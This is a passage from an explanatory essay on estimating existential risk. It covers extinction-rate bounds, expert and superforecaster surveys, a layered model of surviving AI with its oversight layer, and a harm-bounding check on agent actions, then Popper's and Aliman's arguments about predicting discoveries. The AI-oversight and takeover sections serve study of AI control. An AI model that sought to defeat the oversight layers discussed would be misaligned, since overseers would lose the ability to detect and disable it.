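| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance of surviving if the rate is that high, not the chance that the rate is that high. Someone who had thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was ten times as likely as a negligible one would consider the two equally likely after seeing the record. The rates in the one-in-a-million column are much harder to defend, since it would take prior odds of about a million to one in their favor to offset the evidence against them.

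Other evidence agrees with the bounds. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species faces an extinction rate of at most about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be more frequent, at once every 17,000 years by one estimate, but people in southern Africa seem to have thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past 2 million years. Selection effects change the bounds very little unless a species always takes about 200,000 years to develop science.

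This bound is probably the best measurement of an extinction risk that anyone has made, but it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound ignores how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. For example, an asteroid too small to kill everyone could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. The bound still implies that, for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

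The more alarming estimates concern newer dangers. Even the loosest bound in the table limits natural extinction to about 0.7% a century, whereas Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. He attributes most of it to AI, at one in ten, and much of the rest to engineered pandemics, at one in thirty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that human-made risks are probably larger, but their supporting calculation uses much weaker inputs. They take Kennedy's lower figure for the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, a figure nobody has measured. This gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their loosest annual bound for natural causes.

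### Smaller disasters and chains of events

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that researchers can't calculate the frequency of the worst catastrophes directly from past events, because those catastrophes have never happened. Researchers often extrapolate from smaller disasters instead. For example, they fit a curve to the death tolls of past attacks or epidemics and extend it to higher tolls than any recorded, so the estimate depends on the curve's shape where there are no data.

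Near misses can help estimate the rate of rare events. Suppose the true chance that an asteroid of a certain size hits Earth is 0.004 a year. A century of records will then contain no impact about 67% of the time, and a simple count would suggest a rate of zero. But if astronomers had also seen 40 such asteroids pass within ten Earth radii during that century, they could make a better estimate. A circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of Earth's disc, so about one in a hundred asteroids that cross it should hit Earth. Forty passes therefore suggest 0.4 impacts a century, which matches the true rate. This works because the asteroids are about equally likely to cross any part of the circle. It is far less clear what probability of nuclear war to assign to a false alarm.

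Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiply their probabilities. Two groups used the same model of this kind to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic through a laboratory infection that spreads outside the lab. Their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten billion. The whole gap came from how they interpreted the records on laboratory safety.

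Engineers use a more careful version called a fault tree, which joins possible failures with "and" and "or". Its estimate can be badly wrong when failures have a common cause. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail at least 1 time in 200. Bayesian networks deal with this by giving each event a table of probabilities conditional on the events that influence it. Somebody has to fill in the tables, and when there is little evidence the result mostly reflects the priors. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

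### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

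- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They treat these as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. With each layer written as its initial, the probability is

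$$P(D)=P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C\mid\neg T)\,P(\neg A\mid\neg T,\neg C)\,P(\neg O\mid\neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

Each factor is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. The answers for several imaginary evaluators are below.

| Evaluator | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
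| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer, so their results differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep the risk under 5%. The researchers doubt that such confidence is justified, since a ban would need worldwide cooperation and oversight would have to keep working for a very long time. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years.

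These figures are not comparable with Ord's. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count as destruction extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A much lower figure for this century would be consistent with theirs.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but thinks people will fill it in wrongly. If AI becomes very powerful, people will probably use AI to supervise it, and that works only if the supervising systems are aligned. Once alignment has failed, those methods of oversight are gone. Grossi supposes that they make up half of all the ways oversight could succeed, and cuts its chance from 50% to 25%:

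$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.75=9.375\%$$

This is 1.5 times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. If more of the methods depend on a ban that has also failed, leaving only a third of them, the figure is 10.4%.

Grossi usefully warns of a mistake that is easy to make when choosing the inputs, but the warning doesn't show a flaw in multiplying them, and the new figures don't follow from it. In the original formula, the 50% for oversight already applies to a world in which alignment has failed, so anyone who chose 50% with that world in mind has no reason to halve it.

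His next objection is that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. One could add a layer for "everything else", but nobody knows what value to give it. At 50%, it halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi infers that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range. That goes too far, because adding ways to survive can only lower the risk. If the four known factors are right, 6.25% remains a useful upper limit on the risk of destruction by AI. The main weakness is still that nobody knows whether those factors are right.

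Grossi's strongest point is about feedback, where trying to add one layer of safety weakens another. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries to cut research on reactors, and he suggests that this left the world with older and less safe designs. An attempted ban on AI research could likewise leave people with outdated methods of control if somebody builds a powerful system anyway. Suppose that alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that oversight has a 50% chance if nobody tries a ban but only 30% after a ban collapses. Without a ban, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With a ban that has a 20% chance of holding, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%, so attempting the ban increases the risk. The formula can represent this only if it separates a failed ban from one that nobody attempted, which the table above does not do.

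According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic AI risk still tends to convey uncertainty by describing several scenarios without assigning them probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the ways a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely each one is, which would partly make up for the lack of historical data.

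### Experts and superforecasters

Most published estimates of existential risk from AI come from asking people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. In a much smaller survey in 2008, risk experts put the chance of human extinction from all causes before 2100 at 19%.

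Even combining such answers is tricky, because multiplying the experts' median answers can give a different result from taking the median of their overall estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of superintelligent AI at 90% and the chance of extinction, if it arrives, at 1%. A second expert says 50% and 50%, and a third says 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction, but the experts' own overall estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

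Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to question experts in a more structured way. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The questioner's skill also matters. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most of them eventually gave fairly similar estimates, perhaps because they had thought harder or because he had led them.

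The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, is the most thorough exercise of this kind. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project tested more than 2,000 volunteers and found that some consistently beat professional intelligence analysts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the tournament's estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

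| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

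The tournament also asked short-run questions, which the institute has since scored. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and accuracy on these questions did not show whose view of long-run risk was better. In 2026 the institute again found that experts had underestimated AI progress.

That error matters, but it doesn't by itself show that the more worried group was right. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 38% chance of very powerful AI this century by a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Raising the first number to 95% brings the total to only 0.95%, still well below the experts' median. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, which the short-run questions didn't test.

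### What a track record can show

Tetlock's superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions more than 12 months away, and Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell how short-term and long-term skill are related. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record would hardly persuade us, because predicting elections doesn't test knowledge of aliens.

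Another problem is that a habit of exaggerating very small risks is undetectable in practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from a thought experiment. They imagine two people who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score instead uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two people answer different questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions before the logarithmic score is 95% likely to favour the better forecaster. With the Brier score it takes about a trillion.

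Much of the difficulty comes from the example's setup. If both people answer the same questions, the luck they share cancels out, and the logarithmic score needs only about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns a one-in-a-million event, about 460 independent questions are enough to expose the person who keeps answering 1%, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 1% chance that none of the 460 events happened. Researchers testing forecasters on small risks should therefore ask about many of them.

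The scoring rules also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster therefore has reason to choose the higher end of their range. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting. These arguments explain why estimates could be too high but don't show that they are. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left the opposite biases out of their essay because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictive policies.

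No scoring rule can help with forecasts of extinction itself. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on human extinction but can only ask people to answer in good faith. An alternative is to pay people for predicting each other's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did. In some settings, this has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method assumes that people can get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to guess what others will say. But they can now copy the medians that the tournament published.

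Beard and colleagues suggest asking people to forecast events that would reveal something about the danger without causing extinction, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. A good record of forecasting such events would justify some trust in a person's view of nuclear terrorism. It would support their estimate of extinction only as far as extinction depends on the same causes, and it would not test their judgment of how likely such a disaster is to kill everyone.

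### Automated forecasters

This kind of skill doesn't seem to require a human. ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about events that have not yet happened, so the systems can't have seen the answers in training. In 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition on the Metaculus website. An algorithm can therefore already compete with good human judgement on questions with a clear answer within months, even though no one has written down rules for how the world works.

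A program also has a practical advantage in estimating small risks, because it can answer 100,000 questions with care and no person can. Researchers could use the results to check whether the events it rates at 0.1% happen about one time in a thousand. The obstacle would be finding enough questions whose outcomes become known and that are reasonably independent, since 10,000 questions about one financial crisis are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

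Such calibration would still be an average over many subjects. A program could be right about small risks in general but badly wrong about extinction by AI, because the average would include no cases of it. The program would also have learned from what people have written, very likely including the tournament's medians and the arguments behind them. If it answered 1%, it could have found something new or merely compromised between the medians of 0.38% and 3%, and we couldn't tell which from how well it forecast next month's elections. Running the program a thousand times, or asking ten programs trained on similar text, would reduce random variation but wouldn't correct a mistake common to all the answers.

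### Estimating harm before an action

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed using machine estimates to screen an AI agent's actions. Before the agent acts, a Bayesian model would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the agent could proceed only if that probability were low enough. Such a model assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

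Averaging over the theories can conceal a serious danger. Suppose the model gives one theory a probability of 90%, a second 9.9% and a third 0.1%. The chance of harm from some action is 0.001% under the first theory, 0.1% under the second and 40% under the third. The average is about 0.05%, which sounds safe, but the action is reckless if the third theory is true. A cautious model can instead use the highest chance of harm under any theory that remains reasonably plausible, here 40%.

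Probability theory can help decide which theories to count as plausible. If the true theory has a prior of *w*, the chance that evidence ever pushes its probability below δ*w* is at most δ. With a prior of 1% and δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays above 0.05%. If it does, a model that checks every theory above that level will check the true one, and the highest probability of harm it finds will be an upper bound on the real probability.

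This approach works fairly well when different theories fit the same past. Nobody has to choose between them, because they all stay on the list and the one that predicts the most risk sets the limit. However, a strange theory with a modest prior can block useful actions. The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so any choice of cut-off is partly a guess.

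The bound also takes the definition of harm as given, because each theory has to assign a probability to the same event. "A person dies within a day of this action" is clear enough, but "humanity permanently loses its potential" again requires someone to choose a value function, a threshold and a time horizon. If the definition leaves out a comfortable dictatorship, the model will let an agent help to build one even if the bound is valid. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't necessarily limit the total risk. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Some losses might not be traceable to any single action, for instance if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back.

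A person who approves the agent's actions would face all of these difficulties too. The advantage of the calculation is that someone has to write the definition down.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to existential risk forecasts as an academic exercise, but they are concerned about governments acting on them. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. An insurer can justify a premium with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify an impact probability with physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar cases or good theory to draw on, so they can rely only on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers make vague fears seem more precise than they are. Lina Khan, then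 chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of doom and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of measurable things, such as the effects of AI on employment.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can assess a risk without a large set of trials. Engineers had no such set when they warned of a disaster before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion. They have no alternative when they must choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

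A common objection to that principle is that anyone could demand anything by inventing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this reply, because they think those probabilities have no sound basis. But they also rely on an estimate when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that this is a confident claim about the very quantity they consider too uncertain to use.

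How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but do as much harm as 10,000 deaths. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, the policy is worth adopting when the risk exceeds 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 300 times that threshold and the experts' 3% is about 2,400 times it, so the policy is worth adopting on either estimate. It would still be worth adopting if both medians were a hundred times too high. If the policy did as much harm as 10 million deaths, the threshold would be 1.25%, which lies between the two medians. The decision would then depend on which group is right, which nobody knows.

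Writing out the calculation at least shows people what they disagree about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the example of a long dispute in California among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies. An explicit model focused the argument on particular assumptions and goals, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved eventually supported the same plan, which became law. But those organisations could observe much of what their model described. In the calculation about AI, the assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth is as hard to check as the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that there is also no obvious world "without safety measures" to compare the policy with, because companies already try to make their products controllable to satisfy customers.

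## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Any estimate of existential risk over the next century depends partly on what people will discover in that time. They may invent weapons nobody has thought of, or defences against weapons that now look unstoppable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict such discoveries by scientific methods, and that the course of history is therefore unpredictable too. If he was right, forecasts of existential risk have a limit that better computers would not remove. The limit seems real, but it is narrower than it sounds and applies to people as much as to programs.

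### Popper's five steps

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to foretell what comes next. His main example was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the refutation in five steps, following Popper's own summary:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
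2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misguided.

Step 1 is hard to deny. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. Marx may even have made the revolution he forecast less likely, because capitalists could read his books and change their practices to avoid it.

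The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought it almost obvious that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. A professor could tell students that they can't know the answers they don't know, but that wouldn't prove the exam contains any questions they can't answer. Popper's definition likewise doesn't prove that there will be any unforeseen discoveries. This is a fair criticism of his claim to have a strictly logical refutation, but it makes little practical difference. The article also treats it as likely that unforeseen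 discoveries will change history, because they so often have.

People can also foresee a discovery in outline. The same article mentions that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. A forecaster may need only the outline. For example, one can worry about engineered pandemics without knowing which gene somebody will edit.

### Why astronomers can predict eclipses

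Popper knew that scientists sometimes predict events far in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that most scientific predictions are conditional: if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can use conditional laws to predict the date of an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these.

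Even the very well-measured danger of an asteroid impact depends on future knowledge. The probability that Sentry-II gives for an impact is conditional in the same way, because it assumes that nobody moves the asteroid. If people learn to deflect asteroids of that size, this probability will still be correct for an undisturbed orbit, but the real chance of an impact will be lower.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He accepted that trends exist and are worth observing, but he thought a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base a prediction on it. Some forecasters fit a curve to past death tolls and extend it to disasters larger than any on record. On this view, they need a reason to expect that the causes of smaller disasters will still operate at the larger scale.

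He said that his argument rules out social predictions only so far as new knowledge might affect the outcome, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. *Predictions* (2009), a post on the philosophy of social science, defends forecasts of limited outcomes that give a range of possibilities with estimated probabilities, although unrecognised causes may upset them. It calls forecasting the total state of a society "entirely indefensible". A probability of extinction is a forecast of one outcome, not of a whole society, so that objection doesn't clearly apply to it.

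### Predictors that have to predict themselves

Popper admitted that his statement of step 2 was not a proof. He claimed to have formally proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Informally, if a machine could print on Monday the theory it will discover on Tuesday, it would already have discovered the theory on Monday.

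In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) examined three arguments that Popper published in 1950 and did not find them fully convincing. In two of them, Popper essentially argued that a physical machine can't contain a complete enough description of itself. That is a limit on memory and measurement, and Rummens and Cuypers asked whether a limit would remain for a predictor with unlimited powers.

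In his other argument, Popper used Kurt Gödel's theorems about what formal systems can prove. He concluded that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever somebody asks it a mathematical question, and that it could then predict its own response.

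They give a simpler argument based on work from the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose a predictor must write down whether somebody will choose 0 or 1, and the chooser sees the prediction first and always does the opposite. The prediction *P* has to equal the action *A*, but the action is always not-*P*:

$$P=A,\qquad A=\text{not-}P$$

No value of *P* satisfies both conditions, however fast the predictor calculates and however complete its information about how the chooser works. If the predictor is built to write 0 when it finds no solution, it can even compute exactly what will happen: it will write 0, and the chooser will then pick 1. But writing 1 instead would make that prediction wrong too.

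The argument does not depend on free will or human creativity, because the chooser could be a program that reads one digit and prints the other, and the predictor could be a person or a machine. It also works in a completely deterministic universe, even though an observer outside it could predict everything.

Publishing a forecast of existential risk can also change the risk, but unlike the prediction of 0 or 1, the forecast can still be correct. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody is warned, and each percentage point in the published figure leads people to take precautions that cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 10%, but a forecast of 13.3% would lower it to 13.3% and so be correct. At least one correct forecast exists if the true risk varies continuously with the published figure. Finding it requires knowing how people will react,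 which is difficult but not logically impossible.

### Dangers and remedies that nobody has conceived

The physicist David Deutsch applied Popper's argument to the survival of civilisation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which draws on good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He regards estimates of our chance of surviving the century as prophecy, because the outcome depends on knowledge that people have not created. He also thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism, because we can imagine today's problems getting worse but not the solutions that nobody has found. He still expects unforeseen dangers, and thinks the best preparation is the ability to create knowledge and wealth quickly.

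The point about content is right. A panel of the best physicists in 1890 could not have listed nuclear war among the dangers of the next century, because nobody discovered radioactivity until 1896. But a forecaster doesn't always need the content of a discovery to estimate how often discoveries of that kind occur. Suppose new ways of destroying civilisation turn up at random at a rate of λ a year, and each has a probability *q* of leading to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is

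$$1-e^{-\lambda q t}$$

If there are on average two such discoveries a century and each has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk over a century is 9.5%. The formula can include remedies without anyone naming them. If people find a defence in time in half the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, *q* falls to 2.5% and the risk to 4.9%.

Popper's warning about trends applies to both inputs. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, the 9.5% would become 63%. The record for *q* is short and contains no catastrophes. So the formula shows that the risk of unknown dangers can be estimated in principle, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 this century for dangers that people create but have not foreseen is a personal judgement.

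The argument is more damaging to forecasts of permanent oppression than to forecasts of extinction. After extinction, nobody is left to discover a way to recover, but whether a world dictatorship is permanent depends on what its subjects might later learn about resisting it. The 1% chance of escape in Greaves's example would therefore have to include methods that nobody has thought of yet. The argument also matters more for forecasts over a thousand years than for forecasts over ten.

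Popper's limit applies to human forecasters as well as to programs, since a committee can't list the discoveries of the next century either. To argue that it limits only algorithms, someone would have to show that people can do something with new ideas that programs can't.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, claim to have found such a difference. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer somebody with a goal. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete list of such uses in advance. They infer that an algorithm can't deal with them, that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that current AI research therefore can't produce true general intelligence.

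An algorithm doesn't need a complete list of possibilities if it can generate candidates and test them. Nobody can list every possible English sentence, yet a short program can keep producing new ones forever. The argument would be stronger if it were about how a program describes objects. A program that represents objects only by their weight and shape will never find a use that depends on electrical conductivity. But people also lacked the concept of conductivity until somebody developed it, and a robot that could experiment might notice that some materials behave differently.

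Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms exist in a computational environment. This may be an important difference, but a system that can't choose its own goals might still find a new way to achieve the goals people give it. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputed the claim that machines lack a "historicity of internal organization". The commenter took the phrase to mean memory, which language models have in the numbers they learned during training. This reply is incomplete if the phrase also covers how an organism maintains itself, but then one would need to explain why inventing a new tool requires self-maintenance.

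Researchers can test part of this question. *CreativityBench* (2026) evaluates how well AI agents find unusual uses for tools. In one of its prompts, a model must give six uses for a single part of an object, one for normal circumstances and five for emergencies, and the conditions in which each would fail. It must leave out uses too rare to be practically meaningful. This restriction is sensible for a benchmark, but it could exclude the kind of surprising use that Roli and colleagues have in mind, so a high score would not refute their argument.

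### Aliman's stronger version

Aliman, in *Acentric Intelligence*, grants programs more than many sceptics do. She divides intellectual work into four activities, with names borrowed from cosmology.

| Aliman's term | What it means | What programs can do, in her view |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating epistemic matter | Reproducing known theories and open questions | Do it fast and reliably |
| Mining epistemic dark matter | Finding new information that fits known theories | Do it fast, but at some cost in reliability |
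| Generating epistemic dark energy | Producing new information that conflicts with known theories | Do it fast, but at some cost in reliability |
| Epistemic tunneling | Creating a better explanation that changes the whole framework | Nothing |

Tunneling is the kind of step that took astronomers from an Earth-centred universe to one with no centre. Aliman holds that people can take this step but no program ever will, because it is non-algorithmic. If so, a civilisation that leaves its thinking to programs will stop producing fundamentally new theories, including those it needs to survive.

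Aliman's case for this is thin. She mostly appeals to what she considers the best current explanations of intelligence. She also argues that if consciousness were algorithmic, people would be mere parts of a larger algorithm and rational thought would be impossible. But a calculator follows fixed rules and still gets its sums right. A reasoner made of rules could likewise respond to evidence if the rules were good, and she doesn't show otherwise.

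The argument in Aliman's *Epistemic Zeno-Effect* is an analogy with quantum physics, where frequent measurement can stop a system from changing. In an ideal case, a system that would certainly change within a second has a 78% chance of staying as it was if measured ten times in that second, and a 98% chance if measured a hundred times. Aliman suggests that very fast computation may similarly prevent a new theory of the universe from appearing. But a program trying out theories doesn't measure the whole universe at every step, and if speed were the obstacle, a slower computer would remove it.

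Aliman also postulates that an entity that understands only *x* new explanations of the universe can't reliably create one that understands more than *x*. The word "reliably" limits the postulate considerably, because it doesn't rule out occasional success. Evolution understood nothing and produced people who understand a great deal, and a company needs to succeed only once. Aliman accepts that a far more advanced civilisation might, through an unpredictable breakthrough, build a general intelligence that is not an algorithm.

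### A test that no scientist has passed

Aliman proposes a way to challenge her theory by experiment. The makers of a supposed superintelligence must disclose all of its software and hardware and explain why it can create new explanations. It must then produce several paradigm-changing explanations in succession, faster than humanity could. Volunteers from across civilisation judge the results, because she doesn't think a program can recognise a better explanation.

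The tasks come from scales that astronomers use to imagine alien civilisations. On the astronomer Avi Loeb's scale, humanity is near the bottom, in the class of civilisations that are damaging their own planet. The highest class can create a baby universe in a laboratory. Aliman's *Condensation of Algorithmic Supremacy Claims* extends the test to that level.

This is the wrong test for the claim that no program can create a new explanation, because a single new explanation from a program would refute that claim. Charles Darwin and every other scientist would have failed the test, and nobody infers that scientists can't produce new theories. It might be a fair test for a company that claims to have surpassed the whole of humanity.

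Aliman also holds people and programs to different standards. She allows that a person who shows no sign of creativity may have chosen not to take part, but a program has to succeed repeatedly before anyone may even consider that it might be creative. She also takes from Deutsch the view that experiments alone can't refute a theory. A program that passed every task would therefore still not count as creative without a better theory of why algorithms can be creative.

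In *Acentric Intelligence*, Aliman says that refuting her claim would also imply that an algorithm had predicted humanity's breakthroughs, including where and when they happen. Publishing such a prediction would make it false. If a program's output revealed the full content of a theory that people were going to discover in 2040, they would know the theory now. The prediction could come true only if it were kept secret until then.

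### Sixteen impossibility statements

In *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era*, Aliman lists sixteen statements about what algorithms or artificial systems can't do. The statements concern quite different abilities, and each is a single line with a reference to the work it comes from. Aliman says that nobody has provisionally refuted any of them, and that it is irrational to announce superintelligent algorithms until somebody has refuted them all with a better theory.

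| What the statements declare impossible | Numbers in Aliman's list | Would it stop a program from creating a new theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, new scientific theories or consciousness in present-day AI | 1, 3, 8 | Number 3 would, but only for present-day AI |
| An omnipotent general intelligence | 2 | No, since omnipotence isn't needed |
| General or genuine intelligence in algorithms or non-living things | 4, 5, 6, 13, 14, 16 | Probably, if true |
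| Algorithmic consciousness, understanding by classical AI, simulating the human mind, or non-biological agency | 7, 9, 10, 12 | Only if new theories require these |
| Predicting people's creative leaps | 11 | No, since predicting a leap is different from making one |
| Reliably building something superintelligent relative to oneself | 15 | No, since one unreliable success is enough |

Number 15, the postulate about building minds, is an assertion and not the conclusion of an argument. Number 16, the claim that algorithms lack general intelligence, creativity and consciousness, also rests on Aliman's own books and repeats the claim in dispute. The other fourteen refer to other people's work, at least some of which contains arguments that can be examined. For example, number 4 is the argument about uses that cannot be listed, and number 12 is Jaeger's comparison with living systems. Number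 8 comes from the paper *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, so its conclusion depends on consciousness being dynamically relevant.

Number 5 comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can perfectly model the complex system of the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show this to be practically impossible with current mathematics, not logically impossible. They also don't rule out other kinds of theory. A program might create new theories without being a perfect model of a brain, just as an aeroplane can fly without being a perfect model of a bird.

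The length of the list adds less support than it seems to, because three of the statements come from sources that Jaeger wrote or co-wrote, and several others mean almost the same thing. The lack of refutations is also weak evidence, because Aliman's rules make refutation nearly impossible.

### What an AI discovery would show

The third claim, that present-day AI can't create new scientific theories, is the easiest to test. Aliman rejects an assertion that somebody has built an algorithmic scientist, arguing that science necessarily includes tunneling, which programs can't do. This argument assumes the point in dispute. It is more useful to ask what a particular discovery by an AI system would show.

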